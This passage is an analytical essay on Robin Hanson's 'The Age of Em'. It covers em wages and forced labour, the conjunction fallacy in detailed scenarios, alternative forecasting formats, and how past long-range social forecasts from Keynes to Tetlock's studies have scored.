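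Hanson is right that his conclusions about wages, speeds and cooling don't depend on whether workers are free, because a slave needs the same hardware as a free worker. But many other parts of his account do, since slaves could not save for retirement, buy shares through their clans or vote in city elections.

Hanson's argument that low wages leave little profit in slavery is also weaker than it looks. According to the chapter summaries, almost all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. If running an em costs $6,000 a year, a free worker might earn as much as $24,000, and an owner who paid only the running cost would save $18,000. Some of that difference may go towards training, which slaves would need too. But in a market as competitive as Hanson assumes, even a small part of the saving would give slave owners a large advantage. His argument does work at the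 bottom of the range, where wages barely exceed running costs.

A story like "Lena" can't show how common forced labour would be, but it gives a clear example of how it could work. In *Predictive Fictions and Speculative Futures*, Older argues that fiction can remind readers that events happen to real people, not only to "consumers" or "the economy". She admits that some writers make characters act against their nature to serve the plot. Hanson's book has the opposite weakness, since it explains what a spur costs but doesn't portray one in its last hour.

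### Checks for a reader

The same checks work for a novel and an economist's scenario. Vivid detail makes these checks more important because it can make either seem more likely than it is.

Hanson describes ordinary ems at length, most of which are short-lived copies doing office work. In "Lena", qntm focuses on Acevedo, who is an exception, and gives only a few lines to the ordinary scan, which wakes up in a panic.

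One test of an imagined future is whether its prices and quantities are consistent with each other. The article in "Lena" gives no prices, but it includes an estimate that copies of Acevedo have lived more than 152 billion subjective years. Spread over a century at human speed, that is an average of about 1.5 billion running copies, or roughly two-fifths of today's human workforce. Including illegal copies would raise that average tenfold, to more than the number of people alive. If even a modest share of the copies did useful work, wages and economic growth would change enormously, and the story would contain much of Hanson's scenario.

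One test of a detail in a description of the future is whether it would have been kept if it were dull. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* gives the example of *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a pandemic whose makers consulted an expert who had helped to eradicate smallpox. The film would have been much slower with a realistic virus. Its virus kills 25 to 30% of the people it infects, in every age group, within 48 hours, whereas Covid killed about 1% or fewer, mostly older people, and usually took weeks.

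Hanson's cooling pipes pass this check easily. But an economist can be as tempted by a favourite theory as a novelist is by a good plot twist. When Hanson puts his prediction markets in the government of em cities, a reader might ask whether an economist with no stake in them would have done the same.

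## Presenting one detailed scenario when little is certain

A future in which ems earn low wages must be at least as likely as one in which they earn low wages and are religious, because the first includes every case of the second. This conjunction rule of probability holds however well the two details fit together. But religion seems to suit a hard life, so a reader may find the second future easier to believe. *The Age of Em* contains hundreds of such details, and many of them make the scenario more convincing even though each one makes it less probable.

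### The conjunction experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, measured how often people break this rule. They described an imaginary woman, Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

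The result surprised them, so they tried other versions.

| Task | People | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement about Linda | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the first | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
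| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics courses | 36% |
| Rank a patient's likely symptoms | 103 physicians | 91% on average |
| Rank the outcomes of a tennis final | 93 people | 72% |

One medical question described a patient with a blood clot in the lung. Such patients typically have shortness of breath and very rarely have partial paralysis. Physicians tended to rank having both symptoms as more likely than having partial paralysis. Of 62 physicians asked how they had read the question, 60 said they had not taken "partial paralysis" to mean that the patient had no other symptoms.

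Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well a description fits instead of how probable it is. The average ranking of the statements about Linda by probability had a correlation of 0.98 with the average ranking by resemblance. People also rely on how easily they can think of examples. One group's median estimate was that four pages of a novel would contain 13.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing". Another group's median estimate for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter was 4.7, even though these include all the seven-letter words ending in "ing".

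The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed such findings for years, and Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews the claims and counterclaims up to 1996. Gigerenzer argued that errors like this one largely disappear when people think about frequencies instead of a single case. Whoever was right about human reasoning, a reader of scenarios can use this idea. The reader can imagine 1,000 futures with cheap ems and ask in how many wages fall, and in how many wages fall and ems also become more religious. This makes it obvious that the second number can't be larger.

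The experiments compare short statements, so they don't measure how much a long book raises its readers' confidence. Detail can also make readers suspicious. In *Book Review*, Alexander called it "weird" that Hanson predicts so much, and gave the two pages on swearing as an example, but he also wrote that all of it made sense.

### When multiplying misleads

Kulveit applies the conjunction rule to economists' forecasts about AI. Suppose a forecast depends on ten considerations, any of which could reverse the result, and the usual view of each is 60% likely to be right. If the ten are independent, the chance that the usual view is right every time is

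$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. He chose the numbers only as an illustration, but he concludes that an analysis which assumes away this many considerations has almost no practical relevance.

Assumptions about a society are rarely independent. When Caplan checked five pages of Hanson's book, six of the twelve predictions he rejected depended on whether employers would copy robot-like people. Those six will probably tend to be right or wrong together.

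For example, suppose there is an even chance that law and markets stay much as they are. If they do, each of the ten assumptions is 90% likely to hold, and if they don't, each is 30% likely. Each assumption is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 17%, nearly thirty times Kulveit's figure.

Dependence between assumptions can also make a forecast less likely. Kulveit complains that some economists combine conflicting assumptions, for example by treating AI as equipment that firms can easily replicate while expecting comparative advantage to keep human labour valuable. If all we know is that each of ten assumptions is 60% likely, the chance that they all hold could be anything from zero to 60%.

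Many conclusions also depend on only some of the assumptions. If a conclusion depends on just three of the ten, there is a 22% chance that all three are true, even if the assumptions are independent. Sandberg argues in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* that growth is one of these conclusions. He expects the economy to grow radically if capital can be turned almost directly into labour, whatever the sociological details and whether the workers are ems or other AI.

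A detailed scenario can be mostly right even if it is very unlikely to be right about everything. If a book makes 500 predictions that are each 60% likely, on average 300 of them will come true, even though the chance that all of them will is practically zero.

### Hanson's case for a single baseline

Hanson gives his exact scenario much less than one chance in a thousand. A scenario with 66 independent details, each 90% certain, would already fall below one in a thousand. He expects his analysis to be useful for a large cloud of similar futures, and his estimates of at least 30% given his key assumptions and 10% without them are for this broader usefulness. These estimates are hard to check because people could easily disagree about whether the analysis had been useful.

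Hanson is less exact about individual details. The book's chapter summaries give no probabilities. They either use words such as "roughly", "perhaps" and "tend to" or state a prediction flatly, so readers can hardly tell how much more confident he is about low wages than about group singing, which he suggests ems may do more of.

He chose one scenario mainly because this lets him go deep, using each conclusion to reach the next. With ten scenarios he would have to do this ten times. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that someone who builds such a large, integrated work risks losing touch with reality, so he tries to limit his contrarian ideas to one big assumption.

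Detail also makes errors visible. Hanson wanted his description to sound like a history text or a business casebook, because he thinks people are tempted to imagine the future too abstractly. Caplan could test the specific predictions one at a time but found little to reject in the vague ones. Hanson himself told his interviewer that he had perhaps not stressed enough how quickly employers would switch from scanning people at the peak of their careers to scanning younger, more adaptable ones.

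A baseline also gives readers something to vary. A late chapter briefly discusses thirteen alternatives, including smaller cities, weaker computer security and laws against copying. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that radically changes the outcome. For wages, one candidate is the price of hardware. If ems were expensive, most of Hanson's economy would disappear even if emulation worked perfectly.

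Professional scenario planners usually write several scenarios, because a single forecast is almost certain to be wrong. Critics point out that these detailed stories also invite the conjunction fallacy. According to Sandberg, the planners reply that each story makes sense only as part of the set, and that the details are meant to help readers explore what is possible. Hanson can't use this defence as easily, since he develops only one scenario fully and gives the variations much less space.

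Sandberg also thought Hanson had done too little to show that ems are plausible. This made the book look a bit like "if-then ethics", a term used by Nordmann, a critic of speculative ethics, for making an outrageous assumption and working out what would follow. Nordmann considers this a waste of intellectual effort. His objection is stronger now that ems look unlikely to arrive before human-level AI, but it applies mainly to the parts of the book that assume a human mind.

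### Other formats for the same question

How well would other formats answer the question of what happens to wages?

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. Two are based on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, with full automation arriving in 5 years in one and 20 in the other. Comparing the scenarios shows how much wages depend on whether enough difficult tasks remain for people. The paper also calculates lower and upper limits on wages before full automation. The lower limit assumes that the stock of capital stays fixed as automation advances, and the upper limit assumes that investors can adjust it instantly. This range is more informative than a single projection, but readers still have to decide how likely each scenario is.

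An adjustable model lets readers choose their own assumptions. GATE, released in 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, links investment in computing to automation and economic growth, and people can change its settings online. Two economists who disagree about wages could use a model like this to find out whether their disagreement comes from different assumptions about, say, how much computing power the hardest tasks need. But changing a model's settings doesn't change its structure. If the model is built on the assumption that property rights hold, no setting will show what happens to people's incomes when those rights fail.

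Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization, developed a method for choosing policies without predicting wages. They test each policy in many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. For example, a government might compare a retraining programme with a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. Retraining would do little good if machines could do every job. The fund could still pay people in that case, but it might pay little if AI companies made little profit. A combination might do reasonably well in both cases. This method is the best of these formats for someone who has to make a decision, but it gives only an indirect picture of how people would live.

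*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a narrative that gives dates for its events. Its authors include Kokotajlo, who had called Hanson's scenario incomplete, and Alexander. In its account of late 2026, junior software engineers struggle to find work while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. The dates allowed its authors to grade its predictions for 2025 soon afterwards, whereas Hanson's book has no such deadlines. But a month-by-month story is the format most prone to the conjunction problem, since each event seems to lead naturally to the next. Such a story also gives little indication of where wages would eventually settle.

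Hanson's argument about em wages and Korinek and Suh's model both predict that wages will collapse once copies or machines can do all the work. Their agreement is some reason to expect the same result outside either scenario, though both assume competitive markets.

### Wide and narrow analysis

Kulveit thinks there are two sound ways to deal with assumptions that may fail. One is to widen the analysis to include everything that could change the answer, and to give probabilities throughout. If a forecast of incomes depends on property rights, the forecaster has to study who would govern, and if that depends on force, military technology as well. This is hard and crosses many disciplines, but Kulveit considers it necessary for forecasts and policy advice.

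The other way is to narrow the analysis to one question, state the assumptions, and mark clearly where the model stops applying. The mistake is to present a narrow analysis as a wide one. Kulveit says this rarely happens openly. Instead, a paper states its assumptions, and then blog posts, tweets and passing references repeat the conclusion without them.

By this standard, Hanson's book is a narrow analysis, though its many subjects can make it look wide. It follows a single technology under competition and light regulation, and Hanson says so. He is not always so careful. The book's website says that within perhaps a century "ems will displace humans in most jobs", and his own summary says that this future happens "sometime in the next hundred years or so". Someone who read only those lines would think he was predicting ems rather than working out what they would lead to.

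### One claim written out in full

A writer can avoid this mistake by attaching the conditions to each important claim. The example below shows one way to do this for Hanson's prediction about em wages, with "almost all" and "roughly" replaced by numbers that someone could check.

**Claim.** If ems are cheap and people can copy them freely, at least nine in ten paid ems earn no more than four times what they cost to run.

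**Premises**

- Ems do most jobs as well as the people scanned, and cost much less to run than a human worker earns.
- No government or cartel limits copying worldwide.
- Employers can choose among ems of at least 1,000 different people, with about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. These are Hanson's figures.

Low wages are not a premise. They have to follow from the chain.

**Chain**

1. When a wage exceeds an em's running cost and the least it will accept, someone can profit by paying for another copy (economics).
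2. The copy already has the original's skills, so the supply of workers can grow quickly (engineering).
3. More workers competing for the same jobs push the wage down (economics).
4. Some ems accept very low wages, and their copies take most of the jobs (selection, and a guess about human tastes).
5. With so many rivals, no clan can keep wages high by making fewer copies (economics).

Assuming that ems arrive and the other premises hold, there is about a 90% chance that em wages fall far below today's human wages, and about a 60% chance that they fall within the factor of four. Both figures are rough judgements. The second is lower because the claim is stricter, and high training costs could keep pay above the limit in some trades. Monopoly threatens the second estimate less than it seems to, because even a clan with no rivals would charge more than four times its costs only if the elasticity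 of demand for its work was below about 1.3.

The claim would be refuted if the premises held, employers had had time to train and copy workers, and a wage survey found that more than a tenth of paid ems still earned over four times their running cost. High wages under a law that limits copying would not refute the claim, because one of the premises would be false. Designed AI could provide an earlier, weaker test. If many companies sold interchangeable systems that could do a whole job, and prices still stayed far above the cost of running them, that would be a good reason to doubt steps 3 and 5.

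## What happened to earlier forecasts of distant societies

Unlike Hanson, several earlier writers about distant societies gave dates for their forecasts, and many of those dates have passed. According to the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, past forecasters have shown that people can "at least dimly foresee" the social effects of disruptive new technologies. These writers' forecasts offer a limited test of that claim, but a biased one, since people remember some forecasts only because they came true.

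### Keynes on income and leisure

As the Depression deepened, Keynes (1930) predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He relied on compound growth in capital, which multiplies about sevenfold in a century at 2% a year, and on technical efficiency, which he thought was rising by more than 1% a year. His range implies that income per head grows by 1.4 to 2.1% a year. It had grown roughly that fast in the United States since the 1870s, but more slowly in Britain.

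Four years before Keynes's 2030 deadline, output per head is roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and six to eight times in the United States, depending on the historical series. Keynes assumed "no important wars and no important increase in population" when he argued that the struggle for subsistence might soon be over. The Second World War began within a decade, and world population has quadrupled since 1930, but growth still reached the four- to eightfold range he had forecast.

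He also expected people to share the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week. British full-time employees now work 36 or 37 hours, and the average for all workers, including part-timers, is about 32. A normal week in 1930 was about 47 hours, so hours have fallen much less than he expected. Technology would have allowed a fifteen-hour week. If an hour's work now produces about six times as much as in 1930, a worker could match the output of a 1930 week in about eight hours. People mostly used the gains to consume more goods and services rather than to work less.

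Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the distribution of income, because most of the productivity gains since then have gone to the well-off. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, also puts much of the blame on inequality. Inequality helps explain why a cleaner still needs a full week's pay, but not why many lawyers and surgeons work fifty hours a week when they could live comfortably on the pay from fifteen.

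Keynes's essay contains a better explanation for long working hours. He divided needs into absolute ones, such as food, and relative ones, which come only from wanting to be above one's neighbours. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but he expected most people to turn to other things once they had met their absolute needs. Higher pay also means giving up more money for each hour off. His growth forecast needed only a plausible growth rate, but his leisure forecast relied on a guess about how working hours respond to pay. Hanson's forecast of a twelve-hour day for ems also depends on that response.

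### Wells on suburbs

In *Anticipations* (1901), H. G. Wells argued that a city can spread only as far as its people can travel in about an hour. That is about four miles on foot, seven or eight with horses, and thirty on a railway at thirty miles an hour. Area grows with the square of the distance, so going from eight miles to thirty makes about fourteen times as much land available. Wells expected motor vehicles on special roads to compete with the railways. He thought that by 2000 better-off commuters might live a hundred miles out and most of southern England could be a suburb of London.

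Cities did spread as Wells described. The population of inner London fell from about 4.5 million in 1901 to about 2.5 million in the early 1980s, while the surrounding counties filled with commuters. Wells also expected city workers to be able to live in the country between Washington and Albany, and in 1961 the geographer Jean Gottmann named the almost continuous urban region from Boston to Washington "Megalopolis". But a hundred miles was too far for most daily journeys. After the Second World War, planners also kept London's built-up area from spreading further by drawing a green belt around it, a policy that a theory of travel times could not have predicted.

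The book's other forecasts vary in accuracy. Wells thought an aeroplane would probably fly before 1950, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. He could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking, yet German submarines came close to starving Britain in 1917. He expected engineers and scientists to form a new ruling class that would eventually create a world state, but neither has emerged.

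### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organization, is closer to Hanson's format. Kahn and Wiener extended long-running trends into a "surprise-free" projection and then described variations on it. They sketched a leisured American society in which people would work about 1,100 hours a year, in four-day weeks with thirteen weeks of holiday. American workers averaged more than 1,800 hours in 2000, so Kahn and Wiener, like Keynes before them, had overestimated how far working hours would fall.

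The book also lists a hundred technical innovations as very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts separately rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. The best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

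About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications passed, but fewer than half passed in every other field. The economist John Kay, without using a panel, similarly argued that someone who projected the historical pace of change forward from 1966 would have expected far more new materials, drugs and forms of transport than appeared, and would have underestimated only electronics. Albright sensibly advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in which falling costs bring in more users and inventors, but a forecaster in 1967 would have had to know which trends would last.

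Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their hundred forecasts. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them. They also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they put at even odds "give or take a factor of five", or chances of 17 to 83%. Since the hundred were meant to be likelier than these, each should have had a chance above 83%, but fewer than half came true. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though he can't tell how hard the forecasts were, because nobody asked other experts the same questions in 1967.

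Albright's panel mostly scored whether a predicted device arrived, so a forecaster could get full marks for predicting business computers without knowing how they would affect clerks.

### Young and Bell on class and work

Michael Young's *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) is a satire narrated by a smug sociologist in 2034, so scoring its predictions is a little unfair. But Young's method resembles Hanson's. He supposes that Britain gives out jobs strictly by intelligence and effort, and works out what happens to schools, families and political parties. In his story, selective grammar schools prevail over comprehensives, which take everyone. By about 1990, all adults with an IQ above 125 belong to the ruling class. Because schools promote every clever working-class child, the workers lose their natural leaders and eventually revolt.

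England did the opposite with its schools. From 1965 the government pressed local authorities to make their schools comprehensive, and most grammar schools closed or converted. Young's forecast was more accurate on politics. Former manual workers were about 16% of MPs in 1979 and 3% in 2015, and education was one of the strongest dividing lines in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Universities may have taken over the sorting that he expected grammar schools to do. But factories and trade unions, which used to supply working-class MPs, also shrank over this period, so his mechanism is at most part of the explanation.

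The sociologist Daniel Bell called *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) "a venture in social forecasting". He looked for the principle around which an economy organizes itself, and argued that theoretical knowledge was replacing machines and property in this role. He expected work to shift from goods to services, and professional and technical workers to become the most important occupational group. He also thought that universities and research institutes would replace business firms as society's central institutions, and that more decisions would be made politically.

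Manufacturing has since fallen from about a quarter of American jobs to about 8%, and managers and professionals now make up more than two-fifths of the workforce. But services already employed most American workers when Bell wrote, so anyone who extended the trend would have got this right. He was wrong about the role of companies. Knowledge did become more important, but companies acquired much of it. The federal government funded about two-thirds of American research and development in the mid-1960s, whereas business funds about three-quarters today.

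### *The Limits to Growth* and the choice of scoring rule

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model called World3, whose equations link population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources so that a change in one feeds back through the others. In the standard run, which assumes no major change in policy, output and population grow until resources become too expensive to extract, and both collapse during the twenty-first century. The researchers said that their runs showed tendencies, not exact predictions.

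Graham Turner reported in 2008 that thirty years of data had followed the standard run of *The Limits to Growth* fairly closely. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios and found that two scenarios other than the standard run fitted best. One assumes twice the resources and still ends in collapse, and the other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. The four scenarios differed little before about 2020, so the good fit mostly confirms that the world kept growing, which nobody disputed, and a simple trend line would have fitted too.

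The book also contains a more precise forecast, that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million (ppm) by 2000. The level was about 327 ppm in 1972 and 370 ppm in 2000. Whether the forecast counts as a success depends on the rule used to score it.

| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The level reaches 380 ppm by 2000 | Wrong |
| The forecast is within 5% of the true level | Right, since it is about 3% too high |
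| The forecast rise is within 5% of the true rise | Wrong, since it is about a quarter too high |
| The level reaches 380 ppm within ten years of the date | Right, in about 2005 |
| The forecast beats a straight line drawn from the average rise in 1959–1972 | Right, since the line gives 352 ppm |
| The forecast beats a straight line at 1.5 ppm a year, the book's figure for the current rise | Wrong, since the line gives almost exactly 370 ppm |

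This forecast has a number, a date and a reliable series of measurements to check it against. Most long-range forecasts lack at least one of these. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, then commissioned another. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from any of these studies.

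Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no standard of reliability. Others are precise but hard to check. A forecaster predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the commissioned researchers could find no source with a count for that year. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Hardly any study compared their forecasts with a poll or a simple trend, so a forecaster could score well by predicting only the obvious.

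Forecasters also get feedback very slowly. Overcoming Bias' *On Futurism* suggests listening to eighty-year-olds who have done well over three cycles of twenty-year forecasts, but adds that people would mostly ignore them.

### Luu's scoring of futurists

In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu scored futurists' predictions as written. He tried to avoid picking famous successes by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku was right about 3% of the time in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was right about 7% of the time, and the business writer Patrick Dixon about 10%. Several others' predictions, including Alvin Toffler's, were mostly too vague to score.

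Kurzweil's admirers put his accuracy at 86%. Peter Diamandis, who founded a company with him, counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and judged only 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate to be correct. The scoring rule matters less for someone who makes moderate claims. The programmer Steve Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 for predictions he made in 2004, and would get 7 or 8 if predictions that were right about the direction counted.

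Forecasters can also score well by being cautious. Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, and Luu explains that Caplan mostly bets against people who have made wild claims. Betting this way shows good judgement, but it would never produce a description of a very different society.

Luu argues that the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas, usually exponential growth, to subjects they hardly understood. Dixon, for example, saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Yegge and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s knew their field in detail and did much better. However, Luu chose these successful forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison, and they were predicting their own industry.

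Holden Karnofsky of Cold Takes is kinder to science fiction writers such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and thinks they were not "blindly casting about". He concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. He and Luu disagree partly because Luu counts near misses as errors, while Karnofsky leaves them out of the count. Karnofsky's rule is defensible for judging forecasts of a society's broad direction, but a near miss could do more damage in a long chain of inference like Hanson's.

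### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, avoided most of these problems by asking for probabilities in advance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of border changes and secessions. Each forecast's error is

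$$(f - x)^2$$

where *f* is the probability given, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and a perfect forecaster gets zero.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Average error of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average error of other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |

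Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the others. They also beat a formula that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that in forecasts 25 years ahead, specialists gave a higher probability to a country that later declared nuclear weapons than to one that didn't about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage on their own subject, where errors grew about two and a half times faster with the length of the forecast than they did for nuclear proliferation.

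These results are better than sceptics of long-range forecasting expected, but Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about them because the groups were small and people spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

One of their calculations is directly relevant to disruptive change. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average error would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others. People who earn a good record in quiet times by expecting little change will do badly if a very large change happens, and this can't be predicted from their record.

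### How far the record supports Hanson

The best of these writers foresaw the future dimly. They did well on society-wide figures that change slowly, such as income per head and the share of jobs in services. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was only about 3% too high. They also did well where a physical constraint largely determined the outcome, as in Wells's account of suburbs. They did much worse on what people would do with their gains, who would govern and which institutions would last. Comparisons among past societies showed a similar division between what depends on constraints and what depends on tastes.

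But Hanson's claim is about the social effects of disruptive technologies, and few of the successful forecasts predicted such effects. Keynes and Bell extended changes that were already under way. Wells did reason from a new technology to a new way of living, but his forecast is also the one most likely to have been remembered because it was right. A fair test would need a sample drawn from everyone who wrote about motor transport around 1901, including writers nobody reads now. The successful forecasts are also all much less detailed than Hanson's descriptions of em clans or working days.

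None of these forecasts describes a society with a new kind of mind. Wells imagined ordinary clerks with a faster commute, and Young imagined ordinary Britons being chosen for jobs in a different way. Kahn and Wiener came closest, because they included "true" artificial intelligence in their list of 25 less likely innovations, but the list doesn't describe the society that would follow. The failed forecasts of working hours are still relevant, because Keynes, and later Kahn and Wiener, misjudged what ordinary people would want even though they could observe such people every day.
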